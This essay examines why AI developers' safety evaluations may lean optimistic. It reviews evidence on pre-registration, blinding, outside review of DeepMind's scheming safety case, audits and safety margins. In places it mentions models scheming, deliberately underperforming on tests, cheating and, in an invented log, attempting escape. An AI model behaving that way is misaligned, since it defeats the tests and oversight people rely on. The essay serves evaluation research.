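China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a larger count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. The companies had published a safety result for 31 of them, and only nine of those results were available by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

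The companies may have tested many of these models privately. An average of 95 releases per company suggests that many were minor variants, for which a full safety report would be excessive. But when a company publishes no result or conclusion, outsiders can't tell whether it dismissed an alarming score, acted on one or never ran the test.

### The missing columns

The table shows what researchers would have for three invented models if they combined all the counts. It uses the same danger scale as before, with the threshold at 5. Researchers would need the last two columns to calculate a signed error.

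| Model | Who ran the test | Reporting criteria met | Public response to an outside finding | Danger as judged | Danger as later found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Developer | 12 of 20 | None | ? | ? |
| Q | Developer | 6 of 20 | None | ? | ? |
| R | Outside group | 9 of 20 | New safeguard | ? | ? |

Suppose the developers had judged all three models to be at 4. If better tests later put them at 6, 5 and 4, the average signed error would be +1, and the developers would have been too optimistic on average. If the better tests put them at 3, 4 and 2, the average would be −1, and the developers would have been too cautious. The first four columns would be the same in both cases.

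Developers could fairly easily supply the judgments by publishing their best estimate of the danger separately from the release decision. The later measurements are harder to get, but a scored log of overrides would provide some.

In the meantime, researchers could do a simpler count by searching system cards and later updates for every score that a developer revised, and recording whether the revision made the model look more or less dangerous. Google DeepMind's change from 0.15 to 0.72 would count in the opposite direction from a score lowered because a model had cheated. The total would show which direction is more common among published revisions, but it would miss corrections made before publication, which may be most of them. A lopsided total could also simply mean that one kind of flaw is more common.

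## Whether pre-registration reduces the lean

OpenAI's verdict on o3 and Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 were open to dispute partly because neither company had said beforehand which results would lead to the opposite conclusion. Pre-registration means recording the test, the analysis and the decision rule before anyone sees a result. Medical researchers, economists and psychologists have used it for years against a similar problem, so there is some evidence on how well it works.

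### What a plan can fix

Researchers usually hope to find an effect, such as a drug that works. Without lying, they can make one appear by measuring ten outcomes and reporting the best, leaving out participants whose results don't fit, or stopping data collection once the numbers look good. A pre-registered plan removes these options if it specifies the main outcome, the sample size, the grounds for excluding data and the analysis. An AI developer can similarly choose which test counts, void runs, repeat a test until the model passes, or change the score that would cause concern.

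Pre-registration still lets whoever writes the plan choose the test. A developer could register that it will give the model one attempt per task and no search tool, follow that plan exactly, and get a reassuringly low score. A vague plan doesn't rule out much either. If staff promise only to "consider the evidence as a whole", they can reach any conclusion without breaking the promise.

An AI developer hopes to find that its model lacks a dangerous ability, and a small, sloppy test makes that easier to conclude. A plan for a safety test therefore has to set a minimum strength for the test. This matters less in a plan for a drug trial, because a small, sloppy trial makes it harder for the company to show that its drug works.

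### Heart trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did. Investigators had publicly registered all of the later trials before publishing the results, but none of the earlier ones.

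Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than their main one. If the investigators had been free to choose their main outcome at the end, almost half of these trials might have looked successful, not far from the earlier 57%.

Still, a before-and-after comparison like this is weak evidence. The trials went from all unregistered to all registered around 2000, so anything else that changed around then could explain the drop. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit. The institute also helped run nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin found that the use of placebos had hardly changed, which removes one rival explanation, but they accepted that they couldn't show registration caused the drop.

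Another reason for doubt is that 18 of the 25 later trials on their list received their first funding before 2000, the year the registry opened. Those trials may still have been registered before anyone saw their results, but registration can't have shaped their design.

### Registration without a detailed plan

Economists often register a trial without saying how they will analyse it, so researchers can study the effect of registration separately from that of an analysis plan. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 results from 314 articles about randomised trials in leading economics journals and looked closely at those near the usual cut-off for statistical significance. If researchers adjust their analyses until they get a significant result, too many results will land just above the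 cut-off and too few just below it.

Registration alone made no clear difference. Among results near the cut-off, the share that was significant was about 2 percentage points lower in the 83 registered articles than in the rest, a gap that chance could easily explain. But 44 of the 83 also had a detailed analysis plan, and in those the share was about 10 points lower than in registered articles without one. Brodeur and colleagues also estimated that journals were about 1.4 times as likely to publish a significant result as a non-significant one when the trial had a plan, and 2.1 times as likely when it was registered without one.

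This is the best evidence that detail matters, but it has weaknesses. The researchers decided to compare trials with and without plans only after starting the study, so they call that comparison exploratory. The difference disappeared at a looser cut-off for significance. Trials with plans also did no better than unregistered trials, which is hard to explain if plans helped. Researchers who choose to register a trial, or to write a plan, may also differ from those who don't.

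The registrations were often loose, too. About a third of the results in registered articles concerned outcomes that the registration hadn't mentioned.

### Who checks the plan

Some psychology journals go further and offer registered reports. The journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results, so the researchers don't need a positive finding to get published. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared the first hypotheses in 71 registered reports with those in 152 ordinary articles.

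Other researchers have made similar comparisons for weaker kinds of registration. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) examines a registry for parapsychology (the study of alleged psychic abilities) whose staff review every plan for a study meant to confirm a hypothesis. It also describes an earlier comparison of psychology studies that used registries without such review. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) covers sports science.

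| Kind of registration | Hypotheses supported in registered work | In unregistered work |
|---|---|---|
| Registered reports in psychology | 44% | 96% |
| Parapsychology registry with reviewed plans | 16% | 46.6% |
| Sports science, registrations of any kind | 45.5% | 56.7% |
| Psychology registries with little review | About 68% | About 68% |

The gap is largest where someone examined the plan first. But none of these researchers assigned studies to a format at random, and people may choose registered reports for ideas they already doubt or for replicating other people's work. A lower success rate also doesn't prove greater accuracy, because a registered trial can still miss a treatment's real benefit if it is too small.

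Parapsychology is a useful test case because most scientists believe psychic powers don't exist. If they are right, no more than about 5% of hypotheses should come out significant by chance. The unregistered studies exceeded that by about 42 percentage points and the registered ones by about 11. If the two groups were otherwise alike, registration removed roughly three quarters of the excess. The remaining 11 points might come from flaws that registration can't fix, such as letting participants pick up the answers by ordinary means. Some null results may also be missing, since only 38 of the registry's 53 confirmatory studies had posted results.

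The registry's managers reported that almost every submission needed revision before they could accept it. An AI developer's first draft would probably need it too, particularly if its writers prefer to keep some freedom.

### Plans that nobody follows

Even a good plan does little if researchers can depart from it without saying so. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) compared 27 psychology studies with their registered plans, all from articles that had earned a badge for pre-registration. Two studies followed the plan completely, and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 had at least one departure that was not fully disclosed.

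Thirteen studies had undisclosed changes to the statistical analysis, and 12 had undisclosed changes to the rules for excluding data. The changes to exclusion rules should worry anyone designing an AI evaluation, because voiding a run excludes data. In sports science, Bennett and colleagues found that of 134 registered papers with a hypothesis, 93 (69%) had registered either no hypothesis or a different one.

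Many departures from a pre-registered plan are harmless. One team in the psychology sample planned to test 80 children, recruited 81 by mistake and said so. Claesen and colleagues didn't measure whether the undisclosed changes made results look better, so their count is evidence of poor reporting but not necessarily of bias. Their sample also came from the first three years of the pre-registration badge, when researchers were still learning how to write a plan. But readers who saw the badge would reasonably have assumed the researchers had followed their plans.

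### A pre-registered safety evaluation

Pre-registration is still very rare in AI safety testing, but *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) shows that it can be done on a large scale. Gringras tested whether models get different safety scores when scaffolding turns them into agents. Six leading models answered four sets of questions, about social bias, truthfulness, flattery and refusing harmless requests. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which produced 60,112 scored answers.

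The plan listed 29 choices that an analyst could reasonably make in more than one way. It also defined a negligible change as one of up to two percentage points in either direction. An analyst could conclude that a scaffold made no practical difference only if the whole confidence interval lay inside those bounds. Developers who want to rule out a danger could use the same approach, because it stops them from treating a test too small to detect anything as evidence of safety.

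Two of the three scaffolds met the standard. One let the model reason in steps and use simple tools, and the other had a second copy of the model criticise the first answer. Each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. The third scaffold, which split each question into parts for separate calls to the model, lowered the score by 7.3 points. That drop remained significant in all 18 versions of the main analysis, which varied three of the listed choices.

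Fixing the scoring method in advance mattered a great deal. The plan called for software to remove traces of the scaffold from each answer before an AI judge decided whether the model had refused the request. If Gringras had used a simple keyword rule instead, four of five exploratory findings would have been spurious, reversed or exaggerated. An analyst who could choose between the two methods after seeing both sets of scores would have had considerable freedom to reach a preferred answer.

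Gringras also departed from the plan and published a list of the changes, which included a sixth model, a different statistical method, far fewer versions of the analysis than promised, and an error that halved the permitted length of answers from models in scaffolds. The most serious problem was that the questions registered as a test of flattery turned out to be about facts, such as how the model works. Gringras replaced them through an addendum after some data collection had begun, and kept the original questions as a control. The replacements produced the lowest scores of the four sets, so Gringras doesn't seem to have switched questions to get a more reassuring result.

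The 7.3-point drop also needed interpreting. Gringras noticed that the third scaffold often removed the multiple-choice options before passing on parts of a question, so the low score might partly reflect a change in the test. Gringras then fixed the design of a further experiment before collecting its data, and found that asking the same safety questions in open-ended rather than multiple-choice form changed scores by about 5 to 20 points. The scaffold in that experiment passed on the whole question, so the results couldn't establish what had caused the original drop. Still, Gringras handled the suspected artefact well by publishing the bad score, testing the explanation, labelling the new work as exploratory and leaving the original figure in place.

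The study shows that pre-registering a safety evaluation is practical, but it can't show whether doing so would make developers less optimistic. An academic with no model to release ran the study, and its questions concerned everyday behaviour, not dangerous abilities. Its two-point bounds also applied to the average across models, but the scaffold with a critic lowered GPT-5.2's score by 3.9 points and raised Llama 4's by 3.8. A developer should therefore register bounds for its own model.

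### Making a clean result count

Developers also need to work out what a clean result would prove. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave badly. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 would still have a 59% chance of getting through 520 prompts, the size of one widely used test, without giving any.

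| True rate of harmful answers | Prompts needed to cut the chance of a clean result below 5% |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

Existing tests are large enough to catch common faults but far too small to catch very rare ones. Kaur argues that developers should admit that a clean result can't rule out very rare faults, and say what other evidence they are relying on.

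Skilled testers can learn more from fewer attempts, provided that they succeed much more often with dangerous models than with safe ones. If a team gets the harmful behaviour from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If the team also gets it from 85% of safe models, a failed campaign divides the odds by only 1.5. To measure its success rate with dangerous models, the team has to try its methods on a positive control, a model already known to have the ability. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never report the rate.

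The developer can also work out how strong its evidence needs to be from how bad each mistake would be. If missing a hazard is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is as likely to be dangerous as safe before testing, then a clean result has to reduce the odds of danger by a factor of at least 100. Setting that figure before the test prevents staff from deciding, after a weak test, that weak evidence is enough.

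Kaur proposes four reforms:

- Developers register the types of harm, the rates they want to detect, the way they will choose prompts and the rule for deciding.
- They report each result with its uncertainty, and claim only what a test of that size can support.
- Independent bodies keep sets of test questions that developers can't see.
- Outsiders judge whether the design of a test is good enough for the claim.

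These proposals follow sensibly from the arithmetic, but Kaur doesn't test whether they would change developers' conclusions. The sample sizes also assume that prompts are independent. Many prompts are variations on the same few templates, so a set of 520 may provide much less evidence than 520 independent prompts would.

### Thresholds as partial plans

AI developers already pre-register in part when they publish thresholds in advance. But a threshold usually leaves open which tests count, how hard staff will try to bring out the model's ability, when they may discard a run, and which combination of scores would settle whether the model has crossed it. Publishing a threshold is therefore most like an economist's registration without an analysis plan, which made no clear difference.

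Developers can also rewrite a threshold. Anthropic narrowed its biology threshold in 2026, after conceding that Claude Mythos Preview and many other models met the old one if it was read very literally.

Anthropic's stated reason, that it had meant the threshold to capture a much larger change, is a good one, because a threshold that covers almost any useful model can't help a company decide which models need special treatment. Anthropic also disclosed the literal reading, so outsiders could see what the verdict would have been under the original wording. But it settled what the threshold meant when it already had a very capable model, and it chose the reading that was harder to meet. In a clinical trial, this would count as changing the main outcome after the data had come in. Outsiders can't easily check what Anthropic originally intended.

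Developers could make later changes in wording easier to trust by publishing each threshold with a few examples of models that would and wouldn't meet it. If the wording still proved faulty, they could judge the current model under both the old and new versions, and drop the old wording only for models they hadn't yet tested.

### A plan for one dangerous-ability test

Here is an invented plan for testing whether a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help.

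| Part of the plan | What the developer commits itself to |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The model attempts 50 private tasks. Solving 9 or more puts it over the threshold. |
| Minimum elicitation | Staff use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, with full hacking tools, five attempts per task and at least 100 million tokens per attempt. The same setup must bring an older model to at least 90% of its best known score. |
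| Grounds for voiding a task | The logs show a tool failure, a wrong answer key or a leaked answer. The same fault voids every task it affects, solved or unsolved, and staff replace those tasks with new ones. |
| Retest rule | A score from 6 to 11 leads to 50 new tasks. Staff count all 100, and 18 or more puts the model over the threshold. There are no other retests. |
| Action if below | The developer may release the model with ordinary safeguards. |
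| Action if over | The developer holds the model back until stronger safeguards are in place and outsiders have tested them. |
| Action if the test is inconclusive | If the older model falls short of its score, or faults void more than five tasks, staff treat the new model as over the threshold until they have run a valid test. |

The numbers depend on what the developer judges to be dangerous. Suppose it considers a model that can solve 30% of such tasks dangerous and one that can solve 10% tolerable. With a single set of 50 tasks and a limit of 9, the dangerous model would pass 1.8% of the time and the tolerable one would fail 5.8% of the time. With the retest rule, the dangerous model would pass less than 0.3% of the time and the tolerable one would fail at most about 1.3% of the time.

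The retest reduces both kinds of error because it applies to narrow passes as well as narrow failures, and because the first score still counts. If staff could rerun any failing set and keep only the second score, the dangerous model would pass 3.6% of the time. The main drawback is extra testing, since about 38% of tolerable models would need the second set. These figures assume the tasks are independent. If many of them rely on the same trick, the real error rates will be higher.

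The limits on voiding and retesting are adapted from the rules for failing drug batches. The check on an older model is at least as important, because without it the developer could follow the rest of the plan and still use a test setup too weak to find anything.

A pre-registered plan still depends on important judgments, such as which tasks to use and whether solving 30% of them indicates a real danger. An outside reviewer should question those choices before testing starts, when nobody knows whom they will favour. Staff could depart from the plan for a good reason, but they would have to publish both their own verdict and the one the plan would have produced.

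### When tests go out of date

Developers can reasonably object that AI changes too quickly for pre-registration to work. By the time Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, most of its automated research tasks had become too easy to rule anything out. Economists have a milder version of this problem. Brodeur and colleagues point out that researchers can't always follow a plan when conditions are unstable or a trial runs for years, and that better methods may appear in the meantime.

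A plan for an AI evaluation only has to last until staff interpret the scores, which may be a few weeks after they write it. They will need to update the tasks, tools and budgets for each new model, but can keep the same rules on voiding runs, repeating tests and disclosing changes for much longer.

A plan can also cover what happens when a test becomes too easy. Anthropic had decided in advance that high scores on its research tasks would require a closer look. It could also have decided what that look would involve, including how many of the 16 staff answers would count against the model and whose answers it would follow up. The tests would have gone out of date just as quickly, but the company would have had less freedom in choosing what replaced them.

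If staff discover a better way to bring out an ability during testing, the plan should let them use it immediately, because the plan sets only a minimum for elicitation. If the new method helps the model solve more tasks without cheating, the model can solve them. A change that would lower the score can wait for the next plan, unless it corrects a fault on the agreed list. This rule deliberately favors changes that raise the score, so it makes sense only for hazards where missing a dangerous ability is much worse than a false alarm.

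Developers often test early versions of a model during training, so by the time staff write the pre-registration plan, they may know roughly how the finished model will score and could set the threshold just above that. Developers can reduce this risk by fixing the threshold before training starts and by leaving the final tasks with an outside group that hasn't used them on any earlier version. They could then publish the rest of the plan without the tasks leaking into a later model's training data.

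## Blinding, outside review and safety margins

Even with a detailed plan, someone has to judge after the test whether an answer counts as harmful, or whether a strange log shows a crash or an escape attempt. Developers can hide the result from the people who make these judgments (blinding), let outsiders challenge the reasoning, act before a model reaches the danger level, or track how often past reinterpretations proved right. Medical researchers have measured the effects of blinding, but hardly anyone has tested the other remedies.

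### What assessors see when they know the treatment

Blinding an assessor in a medical trial means hiding from them which treatment each patient received. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which a blinded and an unblinded assessor judged the same patients. The assessors decided whether each treatment had succeeded or failed, for example whether a wound had healed.

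| Failures found | Blinded assessors | Unblinded assessors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treatment | 649 | 421 | −35% |
| Comparison group | 686 | 563 | −18% |
| All patients | 1,335 | 984 | −26% |

The unblinded assessors rated all patients more favorably, especially those on the new treatment. On average, this exaggerated the benefit by 36%, measured as an odds ratio (the odds of failure with the treatment divided by the odds without it). If blinded assessors found that a treatment cut the odds of failure by 20%, unblinded ones would typically have found a cut of about 49%.

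In a trial, generous scoring partly cancels out because both groups receive it. A safety test usually compares one model's score with a fixed threshold, so all of the generosity would affect the result.

It also took very few misjudgments to produce the bias. Blinded and unblinded assessors typically agreed about 78% of patients, and changing about 3% of the unblinded assessments would have removed the bias in a typical trial. Similarly, if a model solves 10 of 50 hacking tasks and the threshold is 9, it would drop below the threshold if graders rejected two of its solutions.

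The unblinded assessors were more favourable to the new treatment in 15 of the 21 trials. In one of the others, they seem to have strongly favoured an established intravenous drug over a pill version of it. Bias can therefore favour whichever treatment the assessor hopes or expects will do better, whether new or established. In *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2013) found a similar bias in 16 trials where assessors used a scale, such as one for the severity of an illness. Unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 68%, although the true figure could plausibly be between 14% and 230%.

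The size of the effect is disputed. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, pooled comparisons made within 83 trials and found an exaggeration of only about 14%. Researchers who compare blinded trials with separate, unblinded ones often find no difference. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects* (2020) reports no average difference, and *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a similar result for the blinding of assessors when subjective and objective outcomes are pooled.

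The evidence is mixed for harms, which are closer to what a safety test is meant to detect. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 trials and found that blinding the assessors made no difference on average to the estimates of harm. But in one analysis, the odds ratio for harm was about a third lower in trials where the health care providers knew who was getting the drug.

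Comparisons within a trial are better evidence than comparisons between trials, which differ in many other ways. But the blinded and unblinded assessments within a trial often differed in timing or method, and researchers may be more likely to use both kinds of assessor when they already expect bias. Subjective judgments probably do lean optimistic, but the 36% estimate may well be too high.

### Blinding a model test

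To blind a model test, a coordinator could remove the models' names from the transcripts and mix the new model's transcripts with some from older models. Graders would judge each one without knowing which model wrote it or how close the new model was to the threshold. Staff checking for faults would see whether the tools had worked, but not whether the model had solved the task.

The coordinator can also use the older transcripts to measure the graders' mistakes. If the coordinator includes 40 solutions that experts have already confirmed and the graders reject 10, the graders are wrongly dismissing a quarter of true alarms. Without this check, blinded graders who were lenient towards every model could look fair.

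Graders may recognise a new model from its style, or because it solves problems that no older model could. The coordinator can ask them to guess which transcripts came from the new model and publish how often they were right. Blinding also doesn't fix a weak test setup, since graders can't see an ability that the test never brought out. Graders who find something dangerous must be able to report it immediately, so someone outside the grading team should be able to identify the model at any time.

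People who make the final decision are harder to blind, because they need to know the score. As a partial solution, medical researchers have tried agreeing on their conclusions before learning which group received the treatment. Järvinen, Sihvonen and colleagues describe the use of this method in two surgical trials in *Blinded interpretation of study results can feasibly and effectively diminish interpretation bias* (2014). The researchers saw the results for groups A and B, then wrote one conclusion assuming A had received the treatment and another assuming B had. They learned which group had received it only after everyone had approved both conclusions.

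An earlier proposal was to write two complete papers. Some of the same researchers tried this in 2004, found it very onerous and never did it again. The short version took only slightly longer than writing a single interpretation.

Their second trial compared a common knee operation with a sham one. An outside reader thought the team had wanted a clear finding of no benefit and had been too quick to dismiss signs of a difference after two months. The team looked again and noticed that the groups had differed before surgery. When they adjusted for this, the two-month benefit disappeared, which supported their original conclusion.

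The adjustment may well have been right, but the team made it after learning which group was which, and it explained away the result they were suspected of not wanting. By their own rule, they should label such changes exploratory. The two trials show that the method is practical but, despite the paper's title, they don't show that it reduces bias, because they didn't compare these teams with teams that interpreted their results in the usual way.

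Later trials have added safeguards. In *Ambulatory Care vs Overnight Hospitalization After Anterior Surgery for Cervical Radiculopathy*, the researchers committed to possible interpretations before they had finished following the patients. The *Statistical analysis plan for the 5-year and 10-year follow-up assessments* of the knee trial excludes staff who analysed the earlier results from taking an active part in interpreting the new ones.

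A developer could blind its safety panel by giving it two reports on the same test, one with the real score and one with an invented score on the other side of the threshold. For example, the model might have solved 12 of 50 tasks in one report and 5 in the other. The panel would write down its conclusion for each, including which flaws it would investigate and which runs it would void, before finding out which score was real. Labelling two models A and B would often fail to blind the panel, because everyone would expect the newer one to score higher.

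If the panel wanted to check for leaked answers only when the score was 12, readers could see that the review was one-sided by comparing the two documents. The panel might have a good reason, since leaks raise scores, but then it should also want to check for weak elicitation, which lowers them, when the score was 5. The method fails if the panel already knows roughly how the model did or writes conclusions so vague that they fit either score.

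### Reviewing DeepMind's argument

Outside reviewers can examine the whole argument for releasing a model, including choices that blinded graders never see. This is easier with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when used inside the company, couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer doesn't want.

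DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it were as good as the best humans at acting without detection and had a basic understanding of its own situation. It then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined this argument with a team of six, each working about one day a week for three months. The reviewers first read it separately to avoid influencing one another. They then went through every step looking for "defeaters", or reasons a step might not hold. They listed 20, half of which DeepMind had already acknowledged.

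Some of the main findings were:

- DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm, or made clear whether "inside the company" meant DeepMind or all of Google.
- A model might not need to understand its situation if its instructions or tools supplied the information.
- Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness used the same basic trick, in which the model had to change a configuration file, so they didn't count as eleven independent pieces of evidence.
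- DeepMind hadn't shown that the model wasn't deliberately doing badly on the tests.

The reviewers thought the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini couldn't reliably do these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use.

Some of the reviewers' objections were stronger than others. To show that severe harm doesn't require exceptional stealth, they cited a faulty 2024 update by the security company CrowdStrike and a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Both were accidents, so they challenge DeepMind's broad headline claim more than its argument about scheming. The Knight Capital loss also fell short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe economic harm.

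The reviewers set out to show that the system wasn't safe, which they considered a good way to counter a developer's confirmation bias. We should therefore expect nearly all of their findings to point towards danger. A defeater shows that an argument has a gap, but the model may still be safe. So this review is good evidence that the safety case was weaker than it looked, but we can't use it to determine whether DeepMind's conclusion was too optimistic or too pessimistic, or by how much.

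The review also came too late to affect the original decision. DeepMind's argument covered only models released within about four months, and the review appeared almost a year after the argument. But the reviewers had noticed many of the main problems on their first reading, so an AI developer could get a fair amount of this criticism from a few experienced people in a week or two before release.

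OpenAI adopted safety cases too in November 2026, as it announced in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now requires one review before staff can use a research model and another before release. Staged reviews give people more chances to catch an early misjudgment, but they help less if the same people use the same evidence each time. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. That is evidence that the requirements are a burden, but not that OpenAI's conclusions have become more accurate. OpenAI had already shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before this announcement, so we can learn little about the new process from that decision.

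### Access and the power to veto

Barrett and colleagues worked almost entirely from public documents. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft. METR had much better access when it reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research. It received a non-public document with details of the staff survey, examples of the model's mistakes and internal signs of whether research was speeding up. It could also question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel.

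In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement that let Anthropic review the text before publication. Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto the whole review, but did neither. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

A company's power to veto an outside review can affect the review even if the company never uses it, because reviewers may soften a criticism to avoid a veto. If a company does block its worst reviews, the public sees only the better ones. Anthropic reduced this second problem by letting METR announce that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared.

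The review had an effect. METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey participant who had given no direct answer, so METR dropped its criticism of that account from a second version of the review. It published the original criticism in an appendix, where readers can still see what had been wrong. However, METR began the formal review in March, after Anthropic had released the model.

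How much an outside reviewer can find depends heavily on access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of audit.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could find | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions and a little private information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that need skilled elicitation |
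| 2. Moderate | Months; internal documents, samples of logs and staff interviews | Cherry-picked results and careless practice | Problems outside the sample, and deliberate concealment |
| 3. High | Several years; full access to models and decisions | Most concealment | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; inspections and tamper-evident records | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

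They very roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. In January 2026 they thought that only level 1 was achievable immediately and that level 2 would be achievable by the middle of the year. The top two levels still needed new technology.

A level 1 audit would be a poor check on one-sided review. The auditors would test the model themselves, but they would mostly trust the company's statements about its own tests. At level 2, they would repeat a sample of the company's evaluations and read its decision records, so they could see which results staff had rechecked. They should choose the sample themselves and include tests the model passed, because a company could otherwise show them only its most careful work.

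At the first two levels, companies might still pay their own auditors, which would give the auditors the same conflict of interest as accountants. From level 3 up, Brundage and colleagues would require other funding. Some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could benefit from more auditing, so their interests deserve some scrutiny too.

### Acting before the danger level

A developer can use a safety margin without improving its judgment. It accepts that its estimates of a model's abilities will sometimes be too low and adds safeguards before the model reaches the level it considers dangerous. Google DeepMind uses a version of this, setting "alert thresholds" low enough that, if a model stays below one, its successors shouldn't reach the danger level before the next regular test. Barrett and colleagues see a difficulty in that the company is meanwhile working to improve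 many of the same abilities because they make its products more useful.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. It calls for signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should allow for weak elicitation, models that improve after the assessment and safeguards that people get around. It should also reflect how accurate similar assessments have been. The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

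Developers can work out the size of a safety margin from past signed errors, much as engineers use the ratio of measured to predicted strength. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can solve 30% of a set of hacking tasks. For 20 earlier models, the developer compares its estimate at release with what stronger testing later found. The later figures were 4 percentage points higher on average, and the errors had a standard deviation of 5 points.

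Lowering the limit by 4 points, to 26%, would correct the average lean. But a model estimated at 26% would still have an even chance of being above 30%, because half of the errors are larger than average. How much further to go depends on M and F, the costs of a missed hazard and a false alarm. The developer should act when

chance that the model is above the danger level > F ÷ (M + F).

If a false alarm and a missed hazard are equally bad, a developer should act when the chance of a hazard is above 50%. If a missed hazard is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 5%.

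| Cost of a missed hazard compared with a false alarm | Number of past errors | Act when the estimate reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20 | 26% |
| 19 times as bad | 20 | 17% |
| 19 times as bad | 5 | 14% |

These figures assume that the errors follow a bell curve and are about the same size for every model. With only five past errors to go on, the developer needs a larger margin because it knows less about how wrong it tends to be. Better records could therefore justify a smaller margin, which gives developers a commercial reason to keep them.

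The calculation depends on an accurate record of past errors. If staff later retested only the models they were worried about, verification bias would distort that record. The next model's capabilities may also be harder to elicit than those of the last 20. Hróbjartsson and colleagues warned in 2012 against using their 36% average as a simple correction factor, because nobody can predict the size or even the direction of the bias in a particular trial. An AI developer should be similarly careful about applying its own average to a new kind of test.

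People can also use up a margin, as NASA did when it treated partly eroded seals as proof of spare strength. If a model scores 19% and the limit is 17%, staff may argue that 19% is still far from 30%. The same argument applies to every model inside the margin, so accepting it once would in effect abolish the margin. Staff might also start lowering their estimates slightly because they think the margin will protect them. Finally, a margin is hard to apply to a judgment such as "the model seems unable to replace a junior researcher", unless staff express it as a probability.

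### Keeping score

A scored log would supply those probabilities and, eventually, the record of errors. Staff would add an entry whenever they void or reinterpret a result, or accept a good result from a flawed test. Each entry would give the reassuring interpretation, the probability that it is right, and the evidence that would settle the question. When that evidence arrives, someone who hasn't seen the probability would decide whether the interpretation was right.

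Here is an invented log. The signed error is the probability minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the reassuring interpretation was right and 0 if it was wrong. A positive error again means too much optimism.

| Reassuring interpretation | Probability | Later evidence | Outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A high hacking score came from leaked answers | 90% | The model does badly on new tasks | 1 | −0.10 |
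| A low planning score reflects low ability, despite a single attempt per task | 80% | Its score triples with ten attempts | 0 | +0.80 |
| Two experts were wrong to call a toxin plan workable | 70% | Three new experts find that it wouldn't work | 1 | −0.30 |
| An escape attempt came from a confusing prompt | 85% | The model tries again with a clear prompt | 0 | +0.85 |
| A biology score would stay low if a broken tool worked | 60% | It stays low after a repair | 1 | −0.40 |
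| Average | 77% | | 0.60 | +0.17 |

Staff were 77% confident on average but right only 60% of the time, so they leaned towards reassurance by 17 percentage points. Their Brier score, a common measure of accuracy that averages the squared errors, was 0.32. Lower scores are better, and they would have scored 0.25 by answering 50% every time.

Five entries are far too few to blame anyone. If all five probabilities had been exactly right, staff would still have been wrong at least twice about 32% of the time. The same gap over 50 independent entries would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. A large developer that tests many models could collect 50 entries fairly quickly, particularly if it logged decisions about individual tasks. But entries that share a cause, such as the same faulty tool, would provide less evidence than independent ones.

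Staff also need to settle enough of the entries. Some won't be settled for years, and staff may avoid running the extra test that would settle an entry when they suspect they were wrong. An outside auditor could choose entries at random and require the developer to test them.

The hardest problem may be getting people to write honest entries. An entry of "85% likely to be harmless", written shortly before an accident, would be awkward in court, and OpenAI is already being sued for allegedly ignoring or missing warning signs. Lawyers might advise staff to write less down, or to discuss doubtful results by phone. Regulators could discourage this by requiring the log and treating a missing entry as worse than a mistaken one.
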